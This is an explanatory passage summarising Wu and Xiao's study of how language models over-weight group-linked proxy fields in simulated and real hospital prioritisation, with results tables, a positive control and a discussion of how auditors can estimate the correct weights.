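Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured this kind of error in a simulated hospital. Their procedure was:

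1. Generate patients with 12 numeric fields that have clinical names. Eight fields determine a patient's risk. The other four are proxies, which tend to be higher in one of two hidden groups but at first have no effect on risk.
2. Show a language model two patients and ask which should have priority. The prompt also lists 80 other patients with their risk scores, so the model can work out which fields matter. It never mentions the groups.
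3. Change one patient's proxies from the values that the patient would have in one group to those for the other, and leave everything else alone.
4. Measure how much this changes the model's chance of choosing that patient, averaged over 99 pairs. Each pair appears in both orders.
5. Repeat the test with a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples.

The useless proxies shifted the choices of all four language models, by about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The regression's average shift was zero.

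Wu and Xiao then increased the proxies' influence in steps, until the proxies accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The regression's shift rose from zero to 23 points, but the language models barely adjusted. For every ten points the regression's shift grew, the pooled shift for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen grew by half a point (a slope of 0.05). Adding GPT's results from the main experiment didn't change the slope, although a repeat with GPT alone gave a slope of 0.28.

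DeepSeek shifted by 24 points when the proxies predicted nothing, so nearly all of that shift was unwarranted. When the regression shifted by 23 points, DeepSeek shifted by 21, which was about right. An auditor who measured only the causal effect would see almost the same behavior in both cases.

The regression had an advantage because it assumes that risk is a weighted sum, which is how Wu and Xiao generated the risks, while the language models had to learn this. Many of the shifts also came from pairs on which a model's choice changed with the order of the patients. In one test with examples, DeepSeek's shift fell from 24 points to about 3 when Wu and Xiao kept only the pairs on which it chose the same patient in either order. Neither point explains why the models relied so heavily on fields that the examples gave them no reason to use.

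### Numbers that look like a scale

One explanation is that the models treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four bands. One version of the prompt labeled the bands "level 1" to "level 4", and the other used arbitrary two-letter codes, which carry the same information without suggesting an order.

| Model | Shift with ordered levels | Shift with arbitrary codes | Difference |
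|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +7.3 | +2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | +26.8 | +10.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +10.1 | +4.6 | 5.6 |

The ordered levels produced larger shifts in all four models, though DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Order isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen still shifted by ten points with the codes. (The regression's shift was −5 points in both versions, an accident of the 80 examples.)

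The field names also mattered. Without examples, giving the proxies neighborhood and occupation names instead of biomarker names reduced the shift by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model. Some of this reduction may reflect a sensible interpretation of the names, since a high "community health index" suggests less need. But with the 80 examples, Sonnet's shift under these names rose from −1 to almost 19 points.

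Checking accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a version with six fields, two sets of examples gave Sonnet similar error rates of 27.3% and 25.8%, but shifts of +10.1 and −8.1 points.

### Real hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on records of diabetes patients from American hospitals. The model had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The researchers built a risk rule that used nine clinical fields to predict who would return to the hospital within 30 days, but it did only slightly better than chance. The proxies were the patients' insurer and source of admission, which have no natural order and played no part in the rule. The prompt never stated the patients' race.

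The researchers replaced these two fields with values typical of the other racial group, Black or white, for patients with similar clinical records. Across 1,200 pairs, Sonnet's choices shifted by 0.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The replacement left both fields unchanged in most pairs, but among the 379 pairs where at least one changed, the shift was still only 0.5 points.

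A result near zero could mean that Sonnet ignores these fields, so Wu and Xiao ran a positive control, a test in which the model should respond. They changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and gave Medicaid a weight in the risk rule. Following the new rule exactly would have shifted choices by 10.4 points, but Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3 points.

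Sonnet can therefore respond to a patient's insurer, and it did so almost four times as strongly as the rule justified. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that the control doesn't explain the earlier result, because the control used a stronger and more specific change. The changes in the first test may have raised some patients' scores and lowered others', leaving almost no average difference between racial groups. In that case, race can have a negligible indirect effect on a model's scores even though the model gives far too much weight to insurers for individual patients.

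### Where the reference comes from

In the notation of the hospital example, γ is the weight that a model gives an input, and an auditor can measure it by editing the input. The weight that the input should have is γ\*, which depends on how nurses perform or which patients fall ill. A correlation between group and score does not isolate either weight. The auditor needs outcome data to estimate γ\*, because experiments on the model alone cannot reveal it.

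Wu and Xiao knew the correct weights because they wrote the rules, but employers have to estimate them from performance records. If managers underrate women in those records, inputs that are more common among women will seem to deserve less weight than they do.

Even when γ\* is correct, whether a model should use the input depends on the decision being made. Suppose Medicaid patients return to the hospital more often because they received worse care in the past. A lender or employer who penalized people for such a history would add to the injustice. But a hospital deciding whom to call first would use the same information to give those patients priority, and ignoring it could leave them with fewer calls than they need.
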